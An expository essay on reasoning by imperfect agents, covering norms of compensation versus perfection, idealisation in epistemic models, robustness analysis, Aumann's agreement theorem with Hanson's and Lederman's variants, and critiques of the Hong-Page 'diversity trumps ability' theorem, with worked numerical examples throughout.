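The philosopher Joshua DiPaolo has argued that people who fall short of this ideal should not always copy those who meet it. Staying confident when others disagree may be a vice in someone who makes mistakes, even though a perfect reasoner can do it. If two bookkeepers add up the same column and get different totals, one who never errs should keep her total. But if each is right nine times out of ten, and they err independently, then when they disagree each total has just under a 50% chance of being right. A fallible bookkeeper who stays fully confident, as a perfect one would, does worse as a result. DiPaolo says that there are "better and worse ways of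 being imperfect", and separates norms of perfection from norms of compensation, which specify how to allow for one's faults.

Wolfgang Schwarz objects that this distinction reconciles two demands that seem to conflict but doesn't show that anyone ought to compensate. In the bookkeepers' case, the error rates show why someone ought to, but the objection stands where nobody knows the error rates.

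Julia Staffel is more hopeful about ideals. In *Unsettled Thoughts* (2019), she argues that less irrational credences are generally more accurate and guide action better, and she makes this precise with measures of how far a person's credences are from ideal ones.

A simple case shows how such a gain can be guaranteed. Suppose your credence is 0.6 that it will rain and also 0.6 that it won't, though the two should add up to 1. One way to measure your inaccuracy is to add the squared gaps between each credence and the truth (1 for a true claim, 0 for a false one). Your score is then 0.52 whether or not it rains. Moving halfway to the nearest coherent credences, 0.5 and 0.5, gives you 0.55 and 0.55 and lowers your score to 0.505 in either case. Moving all the way lowers it to 0.5. You also lose less when you bet. At first you would pay 60 cents for a ticket that pays $1 if it rains and 60 cents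 for one that pays $1 if it doesn't, a certain loss of 20 cents on the pair. Halfway to coherence, the certain loss is 10 cents.

The guarantee holds because you moved straight towards the nearest coherent credences, and because the score and the distance both use squared gaps. It doesn't cover other ways of becoming coherent. For example, you could keep 0.6 for no rain and cut your credence in rain to 0.4. Your credences would then be perfectly coherent, but if it rained your score would be 0.72, much worse than when you started.

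The gain also depends on your being free to change every credence that needs changing. Staffel concludes that thinkers who cannot comply with one principle of rationality must also violate others to be as little irrational as possible. Suppose a woman knows that a coin is fair but cannot shake off a credence of 0.8 that it will land heads. For tails she could choose 0.2, which would make her coherent, or 0.5, which is the true chance. The expected squared error of her credence in tails is 0.34 with 0.2 and 0.25 with 0.5, so by this measure she should choose 0.5 and be incoherent.

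The bets she would accept complicate the advice. With credences of 0.8 in heads and 0.5 in tails, she would pay $1.30 for a pair of tickets of which exactly one pays $1, a certain loss of 30 cents. Lowering her credence in tails to 0.2 would make her coherent and protect her from a certain loss. But an opponent who knows the coin is fair could then sell her a ticket on heads for 80 cents and buy one on tails from her for 20 cents, and she would lose 60 cents on average. Which pair of credences is worse depends on what she uses them for and whom she is dealing with.

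DiPaolo and Staffel disagree less than it first seems, because DiPaolo warns against copying what perfect reasoners do, while Staffel recommends moving closer to what they believe. Staffel herself had concluded in *Should I pretend I'm perfect?* (2017) that an imperfect thinker who forms new beliefs by the ideal rules does not always get the best result. Babic adds that updating by Bayes' rule can make an incoherent person's credences less coherent, depending on the data, so luck affects who counts as more rational.

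Sometimes there is no ideal against which to measure a person's reasoning. Daoust illustrates this in *The Comparison Problem for Approximating Epistemic Ideals* with an experiment by Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman. People read about Linda, a philosophy graduate concerned with social justice, and most judge it more likely that she is a feminist bank teller than that she is a bank teller. This cannot be right, since every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. Suppose you make this mistake, learn of it, and sensibly start deferring to others on questions of probability. To measure how far you are from the ideal, you would have to compare yourself with a perfectly rational person who has the same knowledge. No such person can exist, because you know that you have broken a rule of rationality, and a perfectly rational person cannot know this about herself.

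Lipsey and Lancaster's theorem is hard to apply to such cases because it needs continuous variables, and the standard Bayesian requirements are all-or-nothing. Daoust solves this problem by using Staffel's measures of distance, and finds second-best problems there. Even so, the theorem deals with limits on which credences a person can hold together, not with limits on the mental operations she can perform. Someone who cites it to advise people who are short of time or memory is making her own claim that it applies to them. The bookkeepers' case is better evidence for DiPaolo's view because it doesn't need a theorem.

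### Are the norms of rationality idealisations?

Roussos argues that philosophers who prove theorems about ideal reasoners are best understood as building models. The argument develops Mark Colyvan's earlier work on idealisations in normative models into a dilemma. A standard Bayesian agent has an exact credence in every proposition and is certain of every logical truth. If the mathematics is a theory, to be read literally, then rationality must demand both properties, and mathematicians were irrational for not knowing whether Fermat's Last Theorem was true before anyone had proved it. If rationality does not demand this, the theory is false. A model may contain falsehoods, provided it serves its purpose.

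Physicists treat water as a continuous fluid when they study waves and as a collection of particles when they study how ink spreads through it. Neither model is the true one, and neither would work for the other problem. Roussos suggests that Bayesian models likewise suit uncertainty about the world but not uncertainty about mathematics. Such a model needs a "key", like a map's, that specifies which of its properties apply to real people.

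Normative models also contain assumptions that are false of real people but are meant to describe how people ought to be. Someone's preferences are transitive if, whenever they prefer A to B and B to C, they also prefer A to C. Real people sometimes violate this. An economist may assume transitivity because it is roughly true, but a philosopher who assumes it because preferences ought to be transitive has to defend that claim.

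This view makes models harder to criticise. A counterexample from outside a model's intended range does not refute the model, so a modeller can dismiss any awkward consequence as a by-product of the mathematics. To prevent this, Roussos proposes that modellers state the range and the key in advance. This discipline also bars them from inferring that people must have a property simply because the agents in the best available model have it.

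Pettigrew (2020), in *Logical ignorance and logical learning*, removes one of these idealisations. The threat of bets that lose whatever happens is also a standard argument for coherence. Suppose a student has just met a complicated formula and does not yet know that it is a truth of logic. Her credence in it is 0.7, so she would sell for 70 cents a ticket that pays $1 if it is true. Because the formula is a logical truth, the ticket must pay out and she is bound to lose 30 cents, so by this argument she is irrational. Pettigrew, building on a suggestion by Ian Hacking, replies that "whatever happens" should cover every possibility she has not yet ruled out, including some that are logically impossible. Without the idealisation, the argument still requires her credences to fit together across those possibilities, but it no longer requires certainty about every logical truth.

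Others defend the ideal norms as genuine norms that people fail to meet. Carr (2022), in *Why Ideal Epistemology?*, compares them to a library's rules. You ought to return your books by six o'clock. If it is now 5:40 and you are an hour away, you ought to return them tomorrow and pay the fine. Both statements are true, and they differ only in which facts they hold fixed. The ideal norms of belief hold no mental limits fixed, whereas in everyday judgements we excuse some limits, such as calculating slowly, and blame people for others, such as overrating their own driving. Carr finds no principled boundary between the limits we excuse and those we blame, and concludes that only the ideal norms don't depend on convention.

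Thorstad proposes that we hold fixed only a person's cognitive architecture, meaning the features of the mind that stay constant over time and across tasks, such as working memory capacity. Overrating one's driving falls outside this boundary because it is a belief that the architecture produces, and the same architecture could have produced a better one. Thorstad admits that the boundary may not be perfectly sharp, but we still distinguish culpable from innocent ignorance, although that line isn't sharp either.

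Carr says that the second-best state of belief need not be the one closest to the best, so even if she is right, her argument does not justify advising people to imitate the ideal.

*Daniel Greco's Idealization in Epistemology* (Roussos 2024), a review of Greco's book, describes his "modest modeller", who works with a collection of partial models and does not expect to unify them. This modeller fits a model to each problem and goes wrong only by claiming that the model will also handle every elaboration of that problem. Roussos agrees with much of Greco's view but points out that some people want to study failures of reasoning. Telling them that all models idealise does not help if the models leave out those failures. Anyone who wants to advise a bounded agent has the same complaint.

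### Deriving the result again

A modeller who cannot remove a false assumption can replace it with a different one and see whether the result still follows. Changing a number in a model is usually called sensitivity analysis, and comparing models with different idealisations is called robustness analysis. Amartya Sen did something similar in 1970 for comparisons of different people's welfare. Some theorists had assumed that such comparisons are always possible, and others that they never are. Sen defined a range of positions between these two and worked out which results held at each.

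Simon's house seller, who must sell by the third day, is a small example. When offers were equally likely to be anything from $10,000 to $20,000, her minimum prices for the first two days were $16,250 and $15,000. If every offer is instead either $10,000 or $20,000, with equal probability, her minimum prices are $17,500 and $15,000. If only a quarter of these offers are for $20,000, they are $14,375 and $12,500. Her minimum prices depend on the pattern of offers, but in all three cases they fall as the deadline approaches.

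The lowest price the seller should accept can never rise from one day to the next. On any day she could ignore the next day's offer and keep waiting, so waiting is worth at least as much on an earlier day as on a later one. This holds for any pattern of offers, even one that changes from day to day, as long as she knows the pattern and one offer gives no information about the next. A seller who doubts the original assumption can still rely on this result, but not on the figure of $16,250.

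Nancy Cartwright, and later Jay Odenbaugh and Anna Alexandrova, objected that all the variants may share a false assumption, in which case their agreement proves little. The variants above do share one, that offers are independent. Suppose the housing market is either strong, with every offer between $18,000 and $20,000, or weak, with every offer between $10,000 and $12,000, and the seller does not know which. If her first offer is $18,500, she learns that the market is strong and that waiting is worth $19,250, so she should refuse. If her first offer is $11,900, she learns that the market is weak and that waiting is worth only $11,250, so she should accept. Because she should accept the lower offer and refuse the higher one, no minimum price fixed in advance is right for the first day, and trying more patterns of independent offers would not have revealed this.

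Jaakko Kuorikoski, Aki Lehtinen and Caterina Marchionni have defended robustness analysis by narrowing what it is meant to show. A model combines assumptions about what drives the outcome with others that only make the mathematics manageable. If a result still holds when the convenient assumptions change, it does not depend on their particular errors, and the modeller can look for separate evidence about the assumptions that describe what drives the outcome.

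This answer seems fair, though limited. It implies that agreement among models can't replace evidence about the assumptions they share, and that someone has to recognise a shared assumption before anyone can vary or check it. The seller could easily take the independence of the offers for a mere convenience. Once she notices that assumption, the analysis lets her stop worrying about the exact pattern of offers and instead ask an estate agent whether the offers on a house like hers tend to be all high or all low.

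## Does a theorem show that honest people should not disagree?

When two bookkeepers get different totals for the same column, each should lose confidence, because each knows how often the other is right. In 1976 the game theorist Robert Aumann proved a theorem that seems to support the much broader conclusion that two rational people who know each other's opinions cannot keep disagreeing about a question of fact, even if they don't know each other's error rates. Aumann's agents are ideal Bayesians, but the economist Robin Hanson later proved a version for agents who make mistakes. He and others have used such results to criticise how people argue about politics, religion and philosophy.

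### Aumann's theorem

The theorem has two main conditions. The agents must have a common prior, meaning that they would assign the same probabilities if they had the same information. Their opinions must also be common knowledge, meaning that each knows the other's opinion, each knows that the other knows it, and so on without end. If both conditions hold, their opinions are equal. People usually summarize this by saying that such agents cannot "agree to disagree".

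Cowen and Hanson (2004), in *Are Disagreements Honest?*, explain the proof with two witnesses, John and Mary, who see a car speed away. Suppose it is common knowledge that John puts the car's age at *x* years and Mary puts it at *y*. Collect every possible situation in which this is common knowledge and call the collection the common set. John's reasons differ from one of these situations to another (in some he had a clear view, in others he knows a lot about cars), but his estimate is *x* in all of them. So if he knew only that the real situation was somewhere in the common set, his estimate would still be *x*. In symbols, if John's evidence divides the common set *S* into parts *S*₁, *S*₂ and so on, his estimate given only *S* is

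*P*(*S*₁ | *S*) × *x* + *P*(*S*₂ | *S*) × *x* + … = *x*,

because the probabilities add up to 1. By the same reasoning, Mary's estimate given only *S* would be *y*. But they would then have the same information, and with a common prior they would have to give the same estimate. Therefore *x* = *y*.

A die game shows how two people can get to this point. Ann learns only whether a fair die has landed on 1–2, 3–4 or 5–6. Bob learns only whether the roll is low (1–3) or high (4–6). Both know these rules. The die lands on 1, and someone asks them how likely the number is to be even. Ann answers 1/2 and Bob answers 1/3.

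Bob's answer shows that the roll is low, because he would have said 2/3 on a high roll. Ann already knew that, so she repeats 1/2. Bob learns from this that the roll is not 3. If it had been 3, Ann would have known that it was 3 or 4, his answer would have ruled out 4, and she would have changed her answer to 0. That leaves 1 or 2, so Bob moves to 1/2. They now agree, although neither has told the other what evidence they have.

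John Geanakoplos and Heraklis Polemarchakis proved that such an exchange always ends in agreement if the number of possible situations is finite. The computer scientist Aaronson explains why in *Common Knowledge and Aumann's Agreement Theorem* (2015). As long as the two still differ, somebody's next answer must rule out some situations for the other, and there are only finitely many to rule out.

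Hanson (2002), in *Disagreement is unpredictable*, proved that agents with a common prior cannot publicly foresee the direction of their next disagreement. If John says that the car is six years old, and Mary hears him and says three, she should expect his next figure to be three on average. In a real argument, Mary can usually predict that it will be higher than three. So either John and Mary are reasoning badly, or they do not meet the theorem's conditions.

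### Agents who miscalculate

People plainly cannot calculate like a Bayesian, which is one of the theorem's conditions. In the doctoral thesis *Four Puzzles in Information and Politics*, Hanson (1998) complained that earlier models of limited reasoners either assumed one very specific way of calculating or required nearly as much calculation as an ideal Bayesian needs. Hanson instead let agents make any errors, including errors that vary with the state of the world. The thesis's last chapter grew into *For Bayesian Wannabes, Are Disagreements Not About Information?* (Hanson 2003). A Bayesian wannabe is someone who cannot do a Bayesian's calculations but wants her estimates to be as close as possible to those a Bayesian would reach.

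Take two jurors who estimate the probability that a defendant is guilty. In each state of the world, a juror has some evidence, and an ideal Bayesian with that evidence would form a certain estimate. The juror's error is the gap between the two:

actual estimate = ideal estimate + error.

The juror's error can differ from state to state. The juror's average error is the mean of these errors over all the states in the common set, weighted by the prior, so it stays the same whichever state is the real one.

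In a simplified version of the argument, it is common knowledge that the first juror's estimate is 0.7 and the second's is 0.4. The averaging step in Aumann's proof shows that the jurors' ideal estimates have the same mean, *c*, over the common set. The first juror's average error is then 0.7 − *c* and the second's is 0.4 − *c*. The jurors may be unable to calculate *c*, but it cancels when they subtract one error from the other, so both can see that the first juror's average error is 0.3 higher than the second's.

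The jurors must also meet two consistency constraints, both easy to satisfy. First, each must put his own average error at zero, because a juror who thought his estimates were 0.1 too high on average would lower them by 0.1. Second, each must accept the result of the subtraction. The first juror therefore concludes that the second juror's average error is −0.3, while the second believes it is zero. This disagreement of 0.3 is the same size as their disagreement about the defendant's guilt.

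A juror's private information is about which state of the world is real, so it cannot help the juror estimate a number that is the same in every state. Hanson infers that the disagreement is not fundamentally about information. The thesis compares it to a disagreement between two people, one who always uses 3.14 for π and one who always uses 22/7, each aware of the other's method. They differ over a calculation and have no evidence to exchange. The thesis concludes that people who agree to disagree must differ over calculations or priors.

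Under this result, wannabes can agree to disagree about a matter of fact only if they also agree to disagree about a number that is the same in every state. Cowen and Hanson add the condition that wannabes would not agree to disagree about such a number, and it follows that they cannot agree to disagree about any matter of fact. An ideal Bayesian meets this condition automatically, because she already knows all such numbers. A limited agent may be unable to work the number out, and knowing that it is the same in every state does not help her.

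It follows from the theorem that the first juror can't defend a lasting disagreement just by saying that he noticed something the second juror missed. He can still say that the second juror reasons badly, but he needs grounds for this, since the second juror can say the same about him.

### Are most disagreements dishonest?

Cowen and Hanson apply these theorems to ordinary disputes. They call a disagreement honest if each person respects the other's relevant abilities and believes the other is stating their best estimate of the truth. They tentatively conclude that typical disagreements are dishonest. In their view, people have priors that favour their own reasoning, disapprove of such priors in others, and deceive themselves about having them.

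They concede that Aumann assumed a great deal, but argue that similar results hold under weaker assumptions:

- John and Mary need not know each other's exact estimates. It is enough if it is common knowledge that John thinks the car is at least as old as Mary thinks it is. Their estimates have the same average over the common set, so his cannot be higher than hers in some states without being lower in others.
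- They need not be certain that they are both honest or that they heard each other correctly. If they are nearly certain, and nearly certain that the other is too, their estimates can differ only slightly.
- They may have many biases, provided that each has a "rational core". Cowen and Hanson compare such a person to a company full of irrational employees whose truth-seeking chief executive corrects their reports before making any official statement.
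- They need not know every truth of logic, since a model can allow for logical ignorance, as Pettigrew's does.

Robustness arguments like this one are usually weak where several assumptions fail at once. Different researchers proved most of these results separately, each relaxing some assumptions and keeping others. Real people violate all of the assumptions together, and no result on the list covers that case. The comparison with a company also assumes that a sound reasoner is in charge, which a critic would question. Zimper (2008), in *Half empty, half full and why we can agree to disagree forever*, studied people whose beliefs are too vague for exact probabilities and who interpret new evidence with a psychological bias. Such people can agree to disagree even if they start from identical priors. Cowen and Hanson could fairly reply that biased people should not disagree, but the example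 shows that agreement depends on someone correcting the bias.

Their evidence of self-favouring priors is that people overrate themselves. In one survey, 94% of university professors thought they were better at their jobs than their average colleague. In another, almost half of the sociologists surveyed expected to become one of the ten leaders in their field. If "average" means the median, at least 44% of the professors were wrong. But up to half were right, and a professor can't tell from the survey which group she is in.

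### Different starting points

Cowen and Hanson think the common prior is the only assumption that makes a big difference. Many Bayesians think a person may start from any coherent probabilities, and two people who start from different ones can disagree forever without breaking a rule.

Hanson (2006), in *Uncommon Priors Require Origin Disputes*, tries to close this exit. Consider two astronomers with the same data who disagree about whether the universe is infinite. Suppose that the first gives this a probability of 0.8 and the second gives it 0.3, and that both put the difference down to their priors. Hanson asks the first astronomer to imagine a time before anyone had a prior and to think about how nature handed them out. His beliefs about that process are his pre-prior. Hanson then requires his prior to be what he would get by updating the pre-prior on the news of who received which prior:

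*q*(*E* | *p*₁, *p*₂) = *p*₁(*E*),

where *q* is the first astronomer's pre-prior, *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two priors, and *E* is any event. Given the priors that nature actually handed out, he must think the universe 80% likely to be infinite. If nature had swapped them, he would have received the other prior, so the formula gives 30%.

He must therefore believe that his own prior was more likely to favour an infinite universe if the universe really is infinite. It is hard to see why it would be. If the difference comes from genes for optimism and pessimism, for instance, the size of the universe has no effect on which of those genes a person inherits. The 80% and the 30% would then have to be equal, but they are not. An astronomer who accepts this account of where the priors came from cannot keep his differing prior and also satisfy Hanson's requirement.

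The astronomer could appeal to his better training, but training is information, and Aumann's agents pool their information. So Hanson's argument answers someone who accepts the requirement and explains the disagreement by saying "we just start from different places". It is less useful to someone who wants to know what to believe instead. *Confusions Concerning Pre-Rationality* discusses a complaint by Wei Dai, a contributor to these debates, that Hanson does not explain how an agent who violates the requirement could come to meet it. The astronomer learns that his beliefs do not fit together, but not whether 0.8, 0.3 or some other number is right.

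### When one side is plainly right

In 2006 and 2007 Hanson argued about this online with Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes on artificial intelligence and rationality, and the philosopher Nicholas Shackel. One of their examples was the philosopher Peter van Inwagen, who kept disagreeing with David Lewis about metaphysics even though he considered Lewis at least his equal. Van Inwagen suggested he must have some insight he could not communicate. Hanson thought this unreasonable, because Lewis could say the same.

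Yudkowsky took Hanson to be advising that two people who have heard each other out and still differ should each keep moving towards the other's opinion until they agree. He called this the "Modesty Argument". He did not accept it as a general rule, and he listed cases in which one side is plainly right. A person who is awake need not compromise with a dreamer, nor a biologist with a creationist. A superintelligent machine need not doubt itself because some psychiatric patients also believe they are superintelligent. A telephone customer was right to hold out against company staff who insisted that 0.002 cents equalled 0.002 dollars. Meeting them halfway would have given him 0.00101 dollars, about fifty times the correct figure.

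The theorem does not support that procedure anyway. Suppose two people each see one of two coins, and both coins have landed heads. Both people know that the first coin lands heads 60% of the time and the second 50%. The person who sees the first coin puts the chance that both are heads at 50%, and the person who sees the second puts it at 60%. When they exchange these figures, each realises that the other must have seen heads, because someone who saw tails would have said zero. Both then move to 100%, rather than to a figure between 50% and 60%.

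Hanson did not deny that one side can be plainly right, but he asked how people can identify such cases, since feeling that you are in one is a very unreliable guide. People are far too quick to assume that they are the one who is right. He argued that until they find a reason to think they make this mistake less than others do, they should explain disagreements this way less often than they feel inclined to.

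Another participant suggested looking for evidence from outside the dispute. For example, a superintelligence could perform feats that no patient could, and the customer could point to his results in mathematics tests. The customer could also note that the staff were all reading from the same display, and that admitting the mistake might oblige the company to cut many other bills by 99%. Hanson answered that the story was a selected example, and that the company is probably right in most disputes of this kind. That is a good reason for a customer to check his arithmetic, but once he has checked that a dollar is a hundred cents, the general record of customers hardly matters.

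Evidence about a particular person can also be a reason to defer to them. Yudkowsky later described a disagreement with a colleague, Anna Salamon, about how to teach people to ignore sunk costs. He spent months preparing a lesson, while she wanted to improvise one and see what happened. His lesson failed. Looking back, he thought that she had judged which of them was reasoning better at least as well as he had, and that something like the conditions of Cowen and Hanson's argument therefore held between them. He resolved to avoid lasting disagreements with her, but not with everyone.

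The theorem does not apply when someone has such evidence, because it requires each party to regard the other as a competent reasoner, and the customer had good grounds not to. But in far more disputes, neither side has anything to offer except confidence, so the theorem cannot be set aside for this reason.

### Criticism without a remedy

Yudkowsky also asked what van Inwagen should have done instead. Hanson replied that one can criticise a belief without having a procedure that always finds the right one. If someone gives a claim a probability of 0.3 and its denial 0.9, Hanson can object that the two should add up to 1, and he might suggest scaling them down to 0.25 and 0.75. Those are not always the best numbers, but the objection still stands. Similarly, he can criticise two people for disagreeing and suggest a middle position merely to show that reasonable options are available.

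Hanson is right about the general point, but a person who holds both 0.3 and 0.9 has made a mistake, whereas when two people disagree, the mistake may belong entirely to one of them. Cowen and Hanson mention a betting argument that has the same gap. Suppose the first juror would pay 70 cents for a ticket that pays $1 if the defendant is guilty, and the second would sell one for 40 cents. An outsider can buy from the second and sell to the first, and the jurors together are certain to lose 30 cents. But if 0.7 is the correct probability, the first juror breaks even on average and the second bears the whole loss, so the first has no reason of his own to change his estimate.

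There is a weaker argument for meeting in the middle. If two people estimate a quantity as *x* and *y*, the squared error of the midpoint is always lower than the average of their two squared errors, by

(*x* − *y*)² / 4.

The midpoint is an excellent choice for 3.14 and 22/7 because one estimate is slightly too low and the other slightly too high, which makes its error less than a seventh of either estimate's. It is a terrible choice for the telephone bill. The formula guarantees only that the midpoint does better on average than tossing a coin to choose between the estimates. Someone with no idea which of the two is more reliable should accept that guarantee, but good evidence about their reliability usually makes it possible to do better by giving the estimates different weights.

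Shackel's more basic objection was that the theorems describe ideal believers, and anyone who uses these as a standard for actual people has to justify doing so. He said that people do reasonably disagree, so the doctrine that we ought to believe as ideal Bayesians would is false if it rules out reasonable disagreement. Yudkowsky thought the burden of proof was on Shackel, and answered that many well-known fallacies also feel reasonable to the people who commit them.

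Shackel argued that, in his dispute with Lewis, van Inwagen should attend to Lewis's reasons, but that the mere fact that Lewis disagrees is not a premise in an argument about metaphysics. Hanson replied that people make mistakes in such arguments, and that a different answer from another able person is a clue to those mistakes. The example of the bookkeepers partly supports Hanson. A column of figures has only one correct total, which no observation could change, but a colleague's different total is still a reason to add the column up again.

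But we can measure bookkeepers' error rates because someone can eventually establish the right total. Nobody can check the answers in metaphysics this way, so nobody knows how often Lewis or van Inwagen was right. Shackel allowed that facts about ideal believers might be relevant to persons, but he wanted a separate argument connecting the two. Known error rates provide that argument for sums, but the theorems cannot provide it for metaphysics, politics or religion, so anyone who applies them to those subjects has to argue for the connection separately.

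### What each must know about the other

The objections so far concern people's failings, but the philosopher Lederman raises one in *People with Common Priors Can Agree to Disagree* that applies even to agents without failings. He identifies four assumptions in Aumann's proof that the usual statement of the theorem omits. It must be common knowledge which prior the agents share, that each of them updates it in the Bayesian way, that anyone who knows something knows that she knows it, and that nobody updates on a falsehood. Lederman shows that natural ways of weakening any one of these assumptions allow agents with the same prior to agree to disagree.

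His first counterexample fits the die game with one change. Suppose that on a high roll Bob would have a different prior, under which a 5 is four times as likely as either a 4 or a 6. He would then give an even number a probability of (1 + 1)/(1 + 4 + 1) = 1/3, the same as on a low roll, when he has the ordinary prior. Ann always has the ordinary prior.

The die lands on 1 as before, so Ann and Bob in fact have the same prior. Ann says 1/2 and Bob says 1/3. This time Ann learns nothing from his answer, because he would have given it whatever the roll. Bob learns nothing from hers, because she would also have said 1/2 if the roll had been 3. They can repeat their answers forever without either changing their mind. Both are perfectly rational, both know that they share a prior, and each knows the other's opinion. But Bob does not know that Ann knows they share a prior, and this one gap is enough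 for them to keep disagreeing. He cannot rule out a 3, and if the roll were a 3, Ann would think that it might be a 4, and so would not know that his prior was the ordinary one.

It is normal to be uncertain about another person's prior, even though it is odd for a prior to depend on the roll of a die. Lederman's example is scientists who trained in the same way and still disagree after decades of discussion. They may well share a prior, but few could state exactly what it is, let alone be sure that their colleagues could.

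Lederman's examples show that people can share a prior and knowingly disagree without anyone being irrational. Cowen and Hanson's second point, that near-certainty leads to near-agreement, limits how far apart such agents can be if their doubts are small, but the doubts in the die game are not small. Bob thinks there is a 1/3 chance that the roll was a 3, and if it was, Ann would think there was a 1/2 chance that his prior was the unusual one. The examples do not show that Ann and Bob should leave their disagreement unresolved. Bob could tell Ann that his prior is the ordinary one, and after one more exchange of answers they would both say 1/2.

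### The cost of reaching agreement

Agents who meet all the conditions still have to talk to each other to reach agreement, and Aaronson (2004) proved that this need not take too long. Two Bayesians with a common prior can very probably bring their estimates of a probability to within ε of each other by exchanging on the order of 1/ε² bits, regardless of how much they know. That is roughly a hundred bits to come within 0.1 and ten thousand to come within 0.01.

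Aaronson also described a procedure that agents with limited computing power could use to calculate what to say in such a conversation, so that nobody could tell them from perfect Bayesians. Its running time does not grow exponentially with the amount they know, so he concluded that complexity is no major barrier to agreement. But it does grow exponentially with 1/ε⁶, where ε is how close their estimates must come. For estimates within 0.1 of each other, the exponent is about a million, which is far beyond any computer. A faster procedure may exist, but this one does not support the claim that two people who talk for an evening ought to agree by the end.

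*Probability Space & Aumann Agreement* raises the same objection about people. In the die game, Bob had to work out what Ann would have said if the roll had been 3 and she had heard his first answer. In a real dispute, each person would have to reconstruct everything relevant that the other knows from a series of probabilities, which the post calls wildly implausible. *Agreeing to disagree politically* adds that Aaronson's bound requires the messages to be the agents' only source of new information. In politics, new evidence keeps arriving while people talk.

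These costs excuse people for not having reached agreement yet, but less easily for disagreeing in a predictable pattern. Hanson's result that disagreement is unpredictable applies throughout a conversation, not only at its end, and *Agreeing to disagree politically* notes that the result allows for new evidence from outside. If Mary can tell in advance that John will again say the car is older than she thinks, she can see without simulating a perfect Bayesian that one of them is probably giving the other's opinion too little weight, or that they started from different priors. She cannot tell from the theorem which of these it is. She would learn more by asking John what he saw, just as Ann could have told Bob at the start that the roll was 1 or 2.

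## Does a theorem show that diverse groups beat groups of experts?

People who approach a problem differently tend to get stuck in different places, so a mixed group can sometimes solve a problem that none of its members could solve alone. The economist Lu Hong and the social scientist Scott Page went further in *Groups of diverse problem solvers can outperform groups of high-ability problem solvers* (2004), claiming that a mixed group can beat a group of the best individual problem solvers. They imagine an organisation that tests 1,000 capable applicants and wants to hire 20. It could take the top scorers or choose 20 at random, and the paper gives conditions under which the random 20 would do better. Hong and Page summed this up as "diversity trumps ability", and others have cited the result in support of university diversity policies and democracy.

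The paper contains both a theorem and a computer simulation. They are less closely connected than they seem.

### Copies of the best solver

In the model, a problem is a set of possible solutions, each with a value, and everyone wants the most valuable one. The solvers are bounded agents, meaning that each considers only some of the alternatives to its current solution. A solver moves if it finds a better solution and is stuck if it finds none. In a group, when one member gets stuck, another takes over from that point, and the group stops only when every member is stuck at the same solution.

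Hong and Page make four main assumptions about the population of solvers:

- Ability: no solver ever moves to a worse solution.
- Difficulty: no solver can reach the best solution from every starting point.
- Diversity: at every solution except the best, somebody in the population can move.
- Uniqueness: one solver has a higher average score than any other.

*Fatal Errors and Misuse of Mathematics in the Hong-Page Theorem* (Romaniega 2023) gives a small example that meets all four. Each row of the table gives a starting solution, its value, and the solution each solver reaches from it.

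| Start | Value | Solver 1 | Solver 2 | Solver 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *a* | 0.25 | *b* | *a* | *b* |
| *b* | 0.5 | *b* | *c* | *b* |
| *c* | 0.75 | *d* | *c* | *c* |
| *d* | 1 | *d* | *d* | *d* |

If every starting point is equally likely, Solver 1 scores 0.75 on average and the other two score 0.69. Solver 1 gets stuck at *b*, but Solver 2 can go from *b* to *c*, and Solver 1 can then go from *c* to *d*. A group that includes both therefore always finds *d*.

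Suppose a group of ten solvers is drawn at random, with each draw equally likely to produce a copy of Solver 1, 2 or 3. The group has about a 97% chance of including both Solver 1 and Solver 2, in which case it always finds *d*. The rival group consists of the ten best solvers from 100 drawn the same way. About 33 of the 100 will be copies of Solver 1, so the ten best are almost certain to be all copies of Solver 1. They all get stuck at *b*, and together they score 0.75, the same as one of them alone.

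The general proof works the same way. A large enough random group is practically certain to contain, for each solution short of the best, somebody who can improve on it, in which case the group always reaches the best one. A large enough pool contains enough copies of the top solver to fill the rival group, which then does no better than that solver alone. Hong and Page conclude that, with probability one, the random group does better than the rival group for some group size and some larger pool size. An employer can't learn from the theorem whether a team of 20 and a pool of 1,000 are large enough. Hong and Page add that the copies are an artefact of assuming a finite number of solutions, and that in a more general version the best solvers are merely similar.

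### The simulation on a ring

The simulation does without copies. Hong and Page arranged 2,000 points in a ring and gave each a random value between 0 and 100. A solver's method is a list of three different step lengths from 1 to 12. A solver with the list 1, 4, 11 looks one step ahead, then four, then eleven, moves whenever it finds a higher value, and stops when all three checks fail. There are 1,320 such lists. Hong and Page ranked them by the average value they reached from all the starting points, and compared a team of the best with a random team. They also tried larger teams and step lengths of up to 20. These are the average scores over 50 runs:

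| Team size | Longest step | Best solvers | Random solvers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 12 | 92.56 | 94.53 |
| 20 | 12 | 93.78 | 94.72 |
| 10 | 20 | 93.52 | 96.08 |

The best solvers tended to have similar lists, so they got stuck at the same points. The gap narrowed in teams of 20, because the top 20 varied more than the top ten.

The random team's members were individually almost as good as the best team's, though. In a run that Hong and Page call representative, the best solver scored 87.3 alone and the worst 84.3. The ten best averaged 87.1 and the ten random ones 85.6. An employer whose applicants vary widely in ability can learn little from this comparison.

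The theorem also does not explain the simulation, as the mathematician Abigail Thompson pointed out in *Does Diversity Trump Ability?* (2014). Suppose a team has reached the second-highest point on the ring. No solver can move unless the highest point is one of the next 12, which has a 12 in 1,999 (0.6%) chance. Otherwise every solver is stuck, and the diversity assumption is false. The simulation is therefore separate evidence, and it shows that a random team can win even where the theorem does not apply.

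### From the ring to universities and parliaments

Page popularized the result in his 2007 book *The Difference*. Thompson quotes a passage in which Page calls it true "just as 1+1 = 2 is true". In another passage, Page advises employers choosing 200 people from thousands of smart applicants to seek out difference instead of ranking them by a crude score. *Diversity, Ability, and Expertise in Epistemic Communities* (Grim, Singer and colleagues, 2019) lists many later uses of the result. The University of California, Los Angeles, cited the work to support a diversity requirement, and a brief to the US Supreme Court cited it to support diversity in the armed forces. The original paper is also on a University of Calgary reading list, *Diverse and Inclusive Teams Outperform Homogeneous Teams*.

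Solvers in the model have no race, sex or age, and they count as diverse if they search differently. Hong and Page thought it plausible that people's backgrounds influence how they search, but they did not model this. They also warned that groups of mixed identity often have more conflict, worse communication and less trust. The model includes none of these problems. A university that cites the paper therefore needs its own evidence that the students it admits would search differently, and that these problems would not cancel the gain.

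The political theorist Hélène Landemore used the theorem to defend democracy in *Democratic Reason* (2013). As Karge (2025) summarises it in *When Diversity in Voting Trumps Ability*, she argues that a diverse group of less competent people can generally outperform highly skilled experts, so democratic decisions are likely to be better than those of a small expert body. According to the political philosophy blog Bleeding Heart Libertarians (2016), she was much more optimistic about this use of the theorem than Page was.

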